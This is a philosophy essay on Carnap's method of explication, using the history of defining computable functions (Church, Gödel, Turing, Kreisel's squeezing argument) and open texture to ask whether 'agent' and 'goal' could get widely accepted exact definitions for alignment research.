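# What made past explications possible, and whether "agent" and "goal" meet the same conditions

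## What explication is and why agency is a candidate

Explication replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose better. Scientists and mathematicians had been doing this long before the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) named the practice and wrote down rules for it, most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap called the original concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. For example, temperature in degrees is an explicatum for the explicandum "warm".

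Most explications are useful to a few people for a while, but in some cases almost everyone who works with the concept has accepted the exact version and stopped arguing about it. The usual example is the effectively calculable function, a function on the natural numbers whose values anyone can find by a finite step-by-step procedure that needs no ingenuity. Logicians made that notion exact in the 1930s. Some AI safety researchers would like "agent" and "goal" to have exact definitions that are as widely accepted. Whether that can happen depends partly on why the earlier definitions succeeded, and therefore on what was already in place when they were proposed.

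### How an explication proceeds

An explication has two steps. In the clarification step, the person proposing the new concept uses examples, counterexamples and informal remarks to show which use of the old word they mean. In one of Carnap's examples, the word is "salt", in its household sense rather than the chemist's wider one. The word is not explicated until the definition step, which lays down explicit rules for the new concept, or explicatum, here "sodium chloride".

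Carnap pointed out that explication starts with an inexact problem but has to give an exact answer. He concluded that no explicatum is right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for its purpose. He still insisted on clarification, and complained that philosophers ask "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" and try to answer without checking that the question is clear enough to work on. By his standard, one speaker understands another's term well enough if she can predict how he will apply it in most simple, ordinary cases.

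Skipping this step can cause problems that no definition will fix. For example, "the evidence confirms the hypothesis" has two readings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap states in terms of probability. Let P(H) be the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) its probability given E. On one reading, E confirms H when P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold, say 0.9. On the other, E confirms H when P(H | E) > P(H). Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.2 confirms it on the second reading but not the first. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that a few seemingly harmless assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap concluded that some of these assumptions concern the first reading and others the second, so the word "confirms"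 had two explicanda.

Some explications may need a stage between the intuitive concept and the formal one. De Benedetto (2021), in *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, argues this for calculability, where the mathematicians Alan Turing and Andrey Kolmogorov each sharpened the intuitive notion into a different, still informal concept. This intermediate stage may matter a good deal for "agent", for which many people have offered formal definitions but fewer have asked exactly what those definitions are meant to replace.

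### Four criteria for a finished explicatum

Carnap's favourite example concerns whales. "Fish" once meant, roughly, an animal that lives in water, and on that meaning whales and seals were fish. Zoologists replaced the concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called "piscis" to avoid confusion: cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. He insisted that nobody had been refuted. People who called whales fish had applied their own word correctly. The zoologists changed a rule of language, although factual discoveries gave them the reason to. They could also have defined, just as exactly in Carnap's view, a wider concept that kept the whales in. They passed it over because animals that merely live in water have far fewer other properties in common. (The details have aged. Zoologists now exclude whales chiefly on grounds of ancestry, as Justus (2011), in *Carnap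 on concept determination*, points out.)

Carnap drew four criteria from cases like this one, all of them matters of degree. The explicatum should be similar enough to the explicandum that people can use it in most cases where they used the old concept, though he allowed "considerable differences". It should be exact, with explicit rules that tie it into a system of other concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful for stating many general laws if the concept is empirical, or many theorems if it is logical. It should also be simple, but simplicity only decides between candidates that do about equally well on the other three criteria.

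In a later reply to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, Carnap called greater precision the "only essential requirement" for an explication. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, thinks the whale example shows otherwise. On Brun's view, piscis was the better concept for zoology because it changed which animals were included, and it would have been better even if it were just as vague. Brun asks only that the explicatum be no vaguer than the explicandum. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, doubts that a rival concept that kept the whales could have been as exact as Carnap supposed, since "lives in the sea" leaves open whether to include animals that spend only part of their time there.

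Fruitfulness is hard to measure, because anyone can produce endless general statements by trivial rewording, and Carnap never said how to count them. In practice, though, it is often easy to tell which of two concepts is more fruitful. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, expected to find laws connecting it with other quantities, and dropped it when they found none. The same could happen with "agent", since exact definitions are not hard to write and many lead to no laws.

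### Extension and intension

Two terms from logic help describe what an explication changes. A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the way it picks them out. "The shortest month" and "the second month of the year" have the same extension, February, but different intensions, because one identifies the month by its length and the other by its position. If the calendar were reformed, the two phrases could refer to different months.

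The move from fish to piscis changed both. Brun argues that an explicatum can be related to its explicandum even if the old and new extensions don't overlap at all. Set theory offers two well-known stand-ins for the number two, Ernst Zermelo's {{∅}} and John von Neumann's {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the set with no members. They are different sets, so they cannot both be what "two" referred to all along, but mathematicians can do arithmetic with either. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar point about the ordered pair (x, y). Mathematicians need one thing from it, namely that (x, y) = (z, w) only when x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski's set {{x}, {x, y}} meets that condition, as do other constructions, and mathematicians don't worry about which of them an ordered pair "really" is.

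So similarity seems to mean doing the old concept's job in the contexts that matter. When that job is to sort things correctly, only extension matters, but sometimes the job is different. Two people may agree about which systems are agents but disagree about what makes them agents, and it is not obvious whether that disagreement would make a definition of "agent" inadequate.

### Criteria and preconditions

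We use all four criteria to judge an explicatum after someone has produced it, but they do not explain why anyone was able to produce a good one. A precondition is a feature of the explicandum, or of the people who use it, that existed before the exact definition and helps explain why the explication succeeded. For example, people could rank things by warmth before they had thermometers, which is a candidate precondition. Temperature also occurs in many physical laws, but that bears on one of the criteria, and physicists learned it by finding the laws.

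Brun's account of the Mohs scale shows the difference between the criteria for assessing an explication and the conditions that make one possible. The scale orders minerals by which of them scratches which. Before defining anything, the explicator lists what the result must respect. Diamond has to come out harder than most other minerals, and talc as not hard at all. "Harder than" has to be transitive (if x is harder than y, and y than z, then x is harder than z) and asymmetric (if x is harder than y, y is not harder than x). The result also has to help people identify minerals easily. The explicator then defines x as harder than y if x scratches y and leaves a visible mark. Only then can anyone assess the definition against the criteria, and it does well, apart from some minerals that resist scratching differently on different faces. But nobody could have written the initial list for a concept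 with no agreed examples and no ordering, or for one that no mineralogist wanted.

Four candidate preconditions are worth testing:

- Competent users already agree on a stock of paradigm cases, things that clearly do or clearly do not fall under the concept, and they go on agreeing as new cases turn up.
- The concept already has a structure close to mathematics, such as steps, parts or an ordering, which a formal definition can take over.
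- What falls under the concept fixes the target, so that a definition with the right extension counts as a success whatever its intension.
- A community needs the exact concept, because it has a problem that it cannot solve, or cannot even state, with the inexact one.

### Agents, goals and goal-directedness

Provisionally, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, and a goal is an outcome that such a system acts to bring about. Each definition relies on the other, which is one sign that the explication is unfinished. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour or internal workings are organized around bringing about some outcome. A woman hurrying to catch a train is an agent, and a rock is not. Sensible people hesitate or disagree about whether a thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a chess program or a limited company is an agent.

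The term "agent" also needs clarification. The AI industry uses it for a language model that has access to tools and carries out tasks over many steps. That may be a different explicandum from the philosopher's, just as the chemist's salt differs from the cook's, and a good definition of one might not be useful for the other.

Interest in exact versions of "agent" and "goal" comes largely from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to. Its central worries are stated in these terms, for example that training may leave a system with a goal nobody chose. Until "goal" is defined exactly enough, nobody can prove such a claim or measure how far it holds for a particular system.

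The exact version can be any of the three kinds of concept Carnap distinguished: classificatory ("warm"), comparative ("warmer than") or quantitative (temperature). He criticized psychologists and social scientists who, when they found no way to measure something, settled for classifying it and forgot that they could compare. "More goal-directed than" might be possible to explicate even if "agent" is not.

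### How to test a claimed precondition

In hindsight, it is easy to find a feature that seems to have made a successful definition possible. We should test such a claim by asking whether the feature was there before the success, what it contributed, whether it is missing where explication has stalled, and whether any explication succeeded without it.

Temperature does fairly well on priority and on work. Carnap supposed that people ordered things by "warmer than" before they measured temperature with numbers. He had little evidence for this, but Justus reports that later historical research on the thermometer largely supports him. A feature does work only if it rules something out or suggests something. The "warmer than" ordering ruled out a great many possible scales in advance, because in most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, an acceptable scale must give the first thing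 the higher value.

Attempts to explicate the stability of an ecosystem have stalled. Justus describes two exact definitions, each with followers among ecologists. One comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. The other comes from fieldwork and divides the average total biomass of a community by its standard deviation over time, so that less fluctuation means more stability. The mathematical definition gives a yes or no about a model, while the field definition gives a number from data, and ecologists still dispute which features of an ecosystem's behaviour should count as stability. Carnap accepted that several explicata could coexist. But ecologists don't have the near-universal agreement that there is on calculability, and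 since both definitions are exact, a lack of precision doesn't explain the difference. It would help to know whether ecologists ever shared a list of ecosystems that they all called stable.

Searching for successes that lacked the feature is the most severe of these tests, because a single clear one shows that the precondition is not necessary. A failure that had the feature shows only that it is not sufficient. Whales were clear cases of fish until the explication excluded them, so success does not generally require a fixed extension or the survival of every accepted example. Pluto was similarly excluded from the planets. After discoveries of similar bodies left astronomers unsure what to call a planet, the International Astronomical Union ruled in 2006 that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood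 of its orbit. Pluto fails the last requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* entry calls this explication largely unproblematic, but Österblom notes that some planetary scientists oppose it, so it is not settled whether the case counts as a success.

We have few cases to test against, and people chose them because they worked. Österblom observes that Carnap also drew his criteria from concepts that had already served science well. Textbooks do not give comparable coverage to the quantities the psychologists abandoned.

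A successful explication also changes how people see the old concept. Carnap noticed this with "warmer". If someone comes in from the cold and a room feels warmer than before, but the thermometer has not moved, she will now say she was mistaken, though by the older meaning of the word she was not. Children likewise learn that calling a whale a fish is an error. Evidence that users agreed before an explication therefore has to come from what they said and wrote at the time. The best-known successes come from mathematics and the physical sciences, where clear examples, usable structure and an impatient community tend to occur together, so counting cases will not show which of these made success possible.

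## How the calculable function was made exact

The logicians who made "effectively calculable function" exact in the 1930s wrote down what they accepted and why in papers, reviews and letters, so their case can show things that a count of cases cannot. They disagreed along the way. Alonzo Church, at Princeton, proposed an exact definition before Alan Turing did, and it picked out what almost everyone now regards as the right functions. Kurt Gödel, who had proved the incompleteness theorems in 1931, apparently refused to accept Church's definition until he saw Turing's.

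### Calculation by rule before 1930

Before electronic machines, thousands of people in business, government and research did calculations for a living and were called "computers." Logicians' notion of an effective method was an idealized version of this work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), since revised, gives four conditions. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. If nobody makes a mistake, it produces the result in finitely many steps. A person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only pencil and paper. And it needs no insight, intuition or ingenuity. An example is the truth-table test in elementary logic, which checks whether a formula is true whatever the truth values of its letters by trying every combination. The test counts as effective even though a formula with 20 letters has more than a million combinations.

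The wording of these conditions is modern, but earlier writers had already described most of what they require. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a process that would settle, in finitely many operations, whether any given equation of a certain kind has whole-number solutions. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1903 that his test for formulas of propositional logic was so routine that one could easily define a machine to perform it, but that the task was too complex for this to be practicable. Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann spoke in 1921 of "entirely mechanical calculation according to given instructions", without any thinking. So logicians had ruled out ingenuity, and at least Peirce had separated what a routine could do in principle from what anyone could do in practice. But they had not explained what makes a step simple enough to need no ingenuity.

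This gap caused no trouble while people were producing methods, because anyone who sees the truth-table test can tell that it works by rote. It mattered once logicians wanted to prove that some problem, such as Hilbert's decision problem, has no effective method, because such a proof has to cover every possible method. Turing later remarked that ordinary familiarity with the phrase "systematic method" is not enough for this. One has to be able to tell whether any method that someone might propose is allowable.

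For a while it seemed that the primitive recursive functions, which date from 1923, might be all the calculable functions. They start from a few trivial functions, and the main rule for making new ones gives f(0) outright and f(n + 1) in terms of n and f(n). Addition, multiplication and powers can all be defined this way. But in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function that is not primitive recursive, and a general argument shows that such functions must exist. One can mechanically list the definitions of all the primitive recursive functions of one number, f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Let d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. To calculate d(n), one finds the nth definition, works out its value at n and adds one. But d differs from every fₙ at the number n, so it is not on the list. Smith (2010) points out in *Squeezing arguments* that this is a mathematical proof by any sane standard, even though it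 uses the informal concept of calculability. So the informal notion was already definite enough to rule out a proposed formal definition.

### Church's definitions and Gödel's refusal

One of Church's two definitions used the λ-calculus, which he had developed with help from his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser. The expression λx.M denotes the function that takes x to M, and one applies it to an argument by substituting the argument for x in M. Numbers are functions too. The number 2, for instance, is λf.λx.f(f(x)), which applies a function twice. A function on the natural numbers is λ-definable if one can obtain its values by repeated substitution of this kind.

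The other definition used general recursive functions, which Gödel had described in lectures at Princeton in 1934. A function is general recursive if each of its values can be derived from a finite set of equations by substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals. Unlike primitive recursion, this allows unlimited searches, such as finding the least number with a given property. It also blocks the argument about d, because some sets of equations yield no value for some inputs, and no rote method can list exactly the functions whose equations always yield one.

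Church and Kleene proved that the λ-definable functions and the general recursive functions are the same, and in 1936 Church proposed to define effective calculability as membership of this class. Church had reported in a letter to Kleene of 29 November 1935 that Gödel regarded the definition by λ-definability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel suggested to Church that they might instead leave effective calculability undefined, state its generally accepted properties as axioms, and "do something on that basis". Gödel also later said that in 1934 he had not been at all convinced that his own concept of recursion covered all possible recursions.

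Church thought it counted in favour of his proposal that two such different and natural definitions had turned out to be equivalent. Many other definitions have since been shown to be equivalent to them. This agreement is striking, but it proves only that the definitions are either all correct or all incorrect. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what excludes a systematic error, and Elliott Mendelson noted that all the equivalent definitions might capture something related to effective calculability but not identical with it. That worry was reasonable in 1935, since both of Church's definitions worked by substitution in formulas and could have shared the same error.

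Church also had a more direct argument. Suppose that a function F is calculable within some system of logic, meaning that for every number m the system proves F(m) = n for some n. Church argued that F must then be recursive. His argument required each rule of the system to be a recursive operation, but he had stipulated only that each rule must be effectively calculable, and he interpreted "effectively calculable" as "recursive". Wilfried Sieg, a historian and philosopher of logic, called this step the "stumbling block" of the argument. The step took for granted that calculable rules are recursive, when the question was whether everything calculable is recursive. Emil Post, who was working on the same problem in New York, thought the proposal was a working hypothesis. He disliked calling it a definition because he thought that would blind people to the need to keep verifying it.

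### Turing's human computer

Turing came to the problem in 1935 through lectures at Cambridge by Max Newman, who recalled telling the class that a constructive process is one that is purely mechanical. Turing's paper of 1936 is about a person calculating on squared paper, and it tries to say which features of this activity are essential. (Eating and sleeping are not.) Most of the work is done by four limits:

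- The person uses only finitely many kinds of symbol. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that she could not tell them apart.
- She can observe at most some fixed number of squares, B, at one time. To compare two long rows of nines, she has to tick them off a few at a time.
- When she looks somewhere new, the new squares are within a fixed distance, L, of squares she was just looking at. She has to break up longer jumps into shorter ones.
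- Only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation. Her present state and the symbols in view together determine what she does next and what state she will then be in.

Turing added that her work splits into elementary operations, each of which changes at most one symbol, in a square that she is observing.

He then described a machine with a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal conditions. A table determines what the machine does for each combination of condition and symbol. For example, a machine can add one to a number, starting with the scanner on the last digit. If the digit is anything from 0 to 8, the machine replaces it with the next digit up and stops. If the digit is 9, the machine writes 0, moves one square to the left and continues in the same condition. If the square is blank, it writes 1 and stops.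 These eleven rules turn 1299 into 1300 and 99 into 100.

Turing connected the person with his machine by imagining a less restricted one that can scan B squares at once and move L squares at a time. This machine can do whatever the person can, with its internal conditions standing in for her states of mind. An ordinary Turing machine can do everything the less restricted one does, but in more steps. So if Turing's list of essential features is right, a Turing machine can compute every function that a person can calculate by rote. The converse also holds, because a machine's table is a list of instructions that a person could follow.

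The argument depends only on how many states of mind a person has, so it makes no difference whether a human state of mind is capable of more than an arrangement of levers. If the person distinguishes eleven symbols (ten digits and a blank), sees three squares at a time and has twenty relevant states of mind, she can be in 20 × 11³ = 26,620 situations, and a finite table can list what she does in each. Turing also offered a version without states of mind, in which she works at each step from a written note with instructions for carrying out that step and writing the next note.

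The argument has weak points. Turing assumed that a one-dimensional tape can replace two-dimensional paper, and his student Robin Gandy complained that he argued this "much too briefly". In a remark written around 1972, Gödel objected that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. That seems a better objection to the claim that minds are machines than to a claim about someone following fixed instructions, but it does bear on the condition in Turing's list that the number of states is finite.

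### Why Turing's analysis persuaded Gödel

Turing soon proved that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions, so his definition had the same extension as Church's. Gödel had rejected Church's definition but called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt". Kleene concluded in 1981 that Gödel seemed to have accepted the thesis only after Turing's formulation appeared. The evidence for when Gödel changed his mind is rather thin, but several of his later remarks credit Turing. Church also saw an advantage in Turing's definition, writing in a 1937 review of Turing's paper that it made the identification with effectiveness in the ordinary sense "evident immediately".

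Turing's argument was new because it began with the person calculating. Gödel could check each premise by asking whether anyone following instructions by rote could violate it. Another equivalent definition could not have changed his mind on its own, since equivalence had not persuaded him before. In about 1934, he had suggested a similar approach to Church, starting from the generally accepted properties of calculability. He made that suggestion before Turing's argument appeared, so this explanation of his change of mind does not rest on hindsight alone.

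### Three levels of concept

Smith distinguishes three levels at which people have thought about computability. The lowest is an unrefined idea that people get from examples of everyday computation and some vague explanations. The middle level is a much more precise but still informal concept of a function whose values one can find by a finite, step-by-step procedure with small, simple steps, however much time and ink it takes. The highest level consists of formal concepts such as "general recursive" and "computable by a Turing machine".

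The unrefined idea of a function that "can be computed" leaves open whether people or machines do the computing, whether they must finish in a reasonable time, and whether they must obey the actual laws of physics. Smith thinks these questions have no determinate answers, and that people can sharpen the idea in more than one direction. For instance, if any conceivable machine counts, so does one that does each step in half the time of the step before. It would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, and could compute functions that no Turing machine can. On Smith's reading, the claim that calculable functions are the recursive ones, usually called Church's thesis, links the half-sharpened concept, not the unrefined idea, to the formal ones.

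This middle level goes further than Carnap's clarification step. Clarifying "salt" means showing which existing use of the word is meant. Dropping all limits of time and paper from "can be computed" changes the concept, and Smith denies that the result is simply what people were talking about all along.

The partly sharpened concept of calculability seems to have been a separate precondition. It existed before the formal definitions, at least in the rough form that Peirce and Behmann gave it. Without it, nobody could have said that Ackermann's function was calculable in the relevant sense, so the function would not have counted against defining the calculable functions as the primitive recursive ones. Gödel would have had no standard for judging Church's proposal, and Turing would have had no premises for his argument.

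The order of events complicates this, because Church had already found a definition with the right extension when Turing published his limits on symbols, observation and movement. Those limits made the concept much clearer. A rough version of it was evidently enough to write down a correct definition, and the fuller version let people tell that the definition was correct. Turing was arguably completing the precondition and the explication at the same time. Still, he does not seem to have invented the idea. Post independently published much the same idealization of a clerk in 1936, with a worker who moves along a row of boxes and can only mark a box, erase a mark, check for a mark, or step left or right. Both were probably drawing on something that many logicians already had in mind.

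### Different ways of sharpening the idea

There may have been more than one concept at the middle level. De Benedetto, who adds a step to Carnap's two, calls the concept from Turing's analysis "computorability" and the one from Kolmogorov's "algorithmability". He argues that each corresponds to a different modern set of axioms.

Gödel had suggested axioms in about 1934, but in 1993 the logician Joseph Shoenfield wrote that nobody had yet managed to prove Church's thesis from evident axioms, despite strenuous efforts. Sieg uses four axioms to formalize Turing's account of a human calculator. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A natural axiomatization of computability and proof of Church's Thesis*, start from the procedure instead of the person. They assume that a computation passes through a sequence of separate states, that only the structure of a state matters and not how it is written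 down, and that each step depends on a bounded part of the state. Because these three postulates would allow an uncalculable operation in the starting state, a fourth allows only undeniably computable operations there. Dershowitz and Gurevich then prove that any procedure that meets these postulates and starts with only basic arithmetic computes a recursive function, possibly one with no value for some inputs.

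They call this a proof of Church's thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that their theorem does not mention effective calculability, so one still has to accept that the axioms describe it correctly. This is much the same sort of claim as the original thesis. The objection seems right, but the axioms help because someone who doubts the thesis can now be asked which axiom is false.

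Computorability and algorithmability apply to the same functions, which is why mathematicians could ignore the difference for so long. (Agreement is harder to reach when the target is the algorithm itself and not the function it computes.) Gandy provided a further check in 1980 by writing axioms for discrete, deterministic machines, including machines that change any number of symbols at once. He proved that they too can compute only what a Turing machine can. But he noticed that the result fails for some imaginary machines in Newtonian physics, with rigid rods of any length and signals of any speed. The concepts seem to agree because each limits how much of the workspace can affect any one change. Sharpening "computable" without such a limit could lead to a different set of functions.

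### The squeezing argument

Kreisel found a way to show that an informal concept has the same extension as a formal one without first removing all its vagueness. Let I be the informal concept. The argument needs two exact concepts, S and N, and three premises:

1. Whatever is S is I. (S is sufficient for I.)
2. Whatever is I is N. (N is necessary for I.)
3. Whatever is N is S. (This is a theorem.)

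If |X| is the extension of X and ⊆ means "is included in", the premises imply that |S| ⊆ |I| ⊆ |N| ⊆ |S|, so all three extensions are the same.

The first two premises are easy to satisfy for almost any vague concept. For example, a man over seven feet is tall, and a tall man is over five feet. But the third premise fails for "tall", because many men over five feet are not over seven. The extension of "tall" therefore lies somewhere between two exact extensions that differ widely, and no theorem can show that they are the same.

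Kreisel applied the argument to logical validity, and Smith restates it for arguments in a first-order language, the standard formal language with "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". Here I is validity in virtue of form. An argument is valid in this sense if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever objects the world contains and however one reinterprets the names and predicates. This explanation is still vague, in particular about how large a collection of objects one may consider and whether collections too big to be sets are allowed.

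Here S is the property of having a proof in a standard system of rules. Each basic rule preserves truth under every reinterpretation, and any chain of these rules does too, so whatever has a proof is valid.

N is the condition that an argument has no countermodel in the natural numbers, meaning no interpretation there that makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The argument "Some A are B, and some B are C, so some A are C" fails this condition. If A is the even numbers, B the numbers below ten and C the odd numbers, both premises are true, but the conclusion is false because no even number is odd. An argument with a countermodel like this is clearly not valid in virtue of its form, so every argument that is valid in this way satisfies N, whatever one thinks about very large collections.

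The third premise follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem, which constructs a countermodel for any argument that the rules cannot prove. The objects in this countermodel can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, so any argument with no countermodel in the natural numbers has a proof. The three extensions therefore coincide, and showing this does not require deciding how large a collection may be.

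The philosopher Hartry Field presented this as a result about the intuitive notion of validity. Smith thinks this claims too much, since Kreisel had already explained validity as truth in all structures before he began the squeezing argument. With the unrefined notion, either of the informal premises can fail. The standard rules let one infer anything from a contradiction, so "It is raining and it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese" has a proof. Many people would not call it valid, because the conclusion has nothing to do with the premise, so for them S is not sufficient. Others might count "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" as valid, because water could not be anything else. For them N is not necessary, since the argument has a countermodel in the natural numbers, where "water" means the even numbers and "H₂O" the odd ones.

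### Squeezing the calculable functions

In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, Smith (2010) tries the same argument on calculable functions. I is the half-sharpened concept and S is "general recursive". A suitable N is hard to find. Turing machines are too restricted because their tape has a fixed shape, whereas people calculating by hand insert extra sheets and throw old ones away.

Smith uses a much looser kind of procedure, which Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky described in the 1950s. The workspace is a network of cells of any shape, with a limit on how many neighbours each cell can have. At each step the procedure replaces one patch of the network, including its connections, and then moves to a new patch. It follows a finite set of instructions, and each procedure has a fixed bound on the size of its patches and the length of its moves. Smith allows these bounds to be enormous, with patches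 even the size of a galaxy. That would be absurd in an analysis of what people can do by rote, but N only has to include every calculable function. A procedure outside N would need infinitely many symbols, or steps or jumps of unlimited size, and no calculator with fixed abilities could follow it.

The remaining theorem is that every function computable in this way is recursive. Let c(n, j) be a number that encodes the whole state of the workspace after j steps on input n, or 0 once the procedure has halted. Let k be the smallest j for which c(n, j + 1) = 0, so that c(n, k) encodes the final state. Then f(n) = d(c(n, k)), where d extracts the answer from the code. Because every step is bounded, c and d are primitive recursive. Finding k may take a search of any length, which general recursion allows, so f is recursive.

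Smith admits that only a minority think Church's thesis can be proved. Saul Kripke has also defended this view, but with a different argument. He argues that a calculation is a kind of deduction, that first-order logic can express any deduction, and that a Turing machine can find whatever first-order logic can prove. Turing thought that every argument for his thesis was fundamentally an appeal to intuition, and he wrote of a closely related thesis that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". The disagreement is partly about what the word "proof" means. Kripke's argument assumes that first-order logic can express any deduction, Smith's assumes that N leaves nothing out, and neither assumption is a theorem.

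Smith's claim is hard to deny for anyone who already has the half-sharpened concept, but someone with only the unrefined idea could reject either informal premise. If "can be computed" means "within a human lifetime", many recursive functions do not qualify. If it means "by some imaginable machine", then the computable functions include some that no procedure of Kolmogorov and Uspensky's kind can compute.

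## Stable examples that everyone accepts

Logicians could tell that Ackermann's function was calculable before they had an exact definition of "calculable", and this was enough to show that the primitive recursive functions did not include every calculable function. Paradigm cases are useful mainly because they let people reject a proposed definition before they have a better one.

The same thing happens with action and agency. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde consider the idea that an agent is whatever supplies the energy for what it does. A gliding bird counts against this. The wind supplies most of the energy and the bird steers with slight movements of its wings, but gliding to a target still seems to be something the bird does. They also consider using statistics to measure which of two interacting systems influences the other. But someone who dives off a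 cliff and someone who falls off it drop through the air in much the same way, so the statistics would probably miss the difference, although people can see without a theory of agency that only the dive is an action.

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar case in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip, to be rid of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. On the standard theory, an action is roughly a movement caused by the right desires, beliefs and intentions. The climber's intention caused the movement he intended, but he has not acted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, cases like this have been the most serious and persistent problem for the theory.

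A case counts against a definition only if the definition misclassifies it. A useful set of examples therefore has to be varied and include things that clearly do not fall under the concept, though it does not have to settle every case.

### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most empirical concepts have open texture, which means that there are possible cases in which neither past usage nor the facts determine whether the term applies. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) discusses his examples. Suppose that the animal next door looks and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. It could be an extraordinary cat or a new species, and what people have said about cats doesn't settle which. A more realistic example is "mother", now that one woman can provide the egg, another carry the fetus and a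 third bring up the child.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" and "heap" are vague because people use them unsteadily, and a more precise rule can fix that, such as calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. "Gold" has open texture. People use it quite steadily, but a metal might pass every chemical test for gold and give off a new kind of radiation, and nobody can write rules in advance for every such surprise. When one occurs, speakers can decide the case, let the word have two senses, or coin a new term, such as "gestational mother" for a woman who carries a child conceived from another woman's egg. They continue to agree about ordinary mothers while they settle the new case.

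Waismann thought mathematical concepts had no open texture, because giving a triangle's three sides describes it completely. Shapiro (2025) disagrees in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*. He thinks open texture has been more the rule than the exception in the history of mathematics, and his main examples are polyhedra and computability. If he is right, even the most successful explications started from concepts with unsettled boundaries.

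### Euler's formula and the picture frame

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in how many corners or vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) such solids have: V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Shapiro takes the rest of the story from Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue in which a teacher offers a class the following proof, applied here to the cube:

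1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest out flat. Now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Every diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same: 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Take away the triangles one at a time, from the outside in. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither changes the total.
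4. A single triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the face removed at the start gives 2.

The students then produce counterexamples, including a picture frame. If its four sides meet at mitred corners and the joints count as edges, it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The proof fails at the first step, because a frame with one face missing will not lie flat without overlapping itself. Another counterexample is a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

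Shapiro describes four responses:

- The frame is a "monster" and not a real polyhedron. In an extreme version, a polyhedron is by definition any solid for which the proof works. The class quickly dismisses this, since it turns the proof into a definition.
- The theorem should cover only convex, "simple" polyhedra. This is safe, but it ignores the fact that the formula also holds for some polyhedra that are not convex.
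- The formula is false, and the notion of a polyhedron is too disorderly for mathematics. People who take this view tend to lose interest in it.
- The formula is false as it stands, but there may be a more general theorem that covers the cube and the frame together. One such theorem is V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes that go right through the solid. (It applies when the surface is all in one piece and no face is ring-shaped.) It gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the frame.

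On Shapiro's reading, nothing that mathematicians had said or done before the counterexamples determined whether a picture frame was a polyhedron. Euclid had still proved theorems about polyhedra. When the question came up, mathematicians had to decide, and they learned a lot about space by examining the proof's hidden assumptions and by looking for a more general theorem.

Lakatos's dialogue is a tidied reconstruction, so it is imperfect evidence of what mathematicians thought at the time. But it shows how people can disagree about a concept's borderline cases while still agreeing on the clear ones. The cube remains a polyhedron under all four responses. Everyone also agrees on how many edges the frame has, and they disagree only about how to treat the frame.

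### Borderline cases of computability

Computability had unsettled borders too. Shapiro's first example is whether a computable function must be feasible to compute. The universe does not contain enough particles to write out the value of an Ackermann function for the inputs 5 and 5. In early debates about Church's thesis, some leading mathematicians and logicians denied that certain recursive functions were computable, because nobody could feasibly compute them. So Ackermann's function was a clear case only for people who had already agreed to ignore limits of time and paper. This weakens the usual account, in which people agree on the examples first and sharpen the concept later.

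Shapiro's other example is partial functions, which have no value for some inputs. Let h(n) be 1 if the nth Turing machine stops when started on a blank tape, and have no value if it never stops. To calculate h(n), one can run the machine and write down 1 if it stops. The function h is computable on the usual definition, because this method gives the right value whenever there is one and otherwise gives nothing. The philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley argued in 2013 that this definition is wrong because the method must also register when there is no value. No method can do that for h, since it would have to detect every machine that never stops, so h is not computable on their definition.

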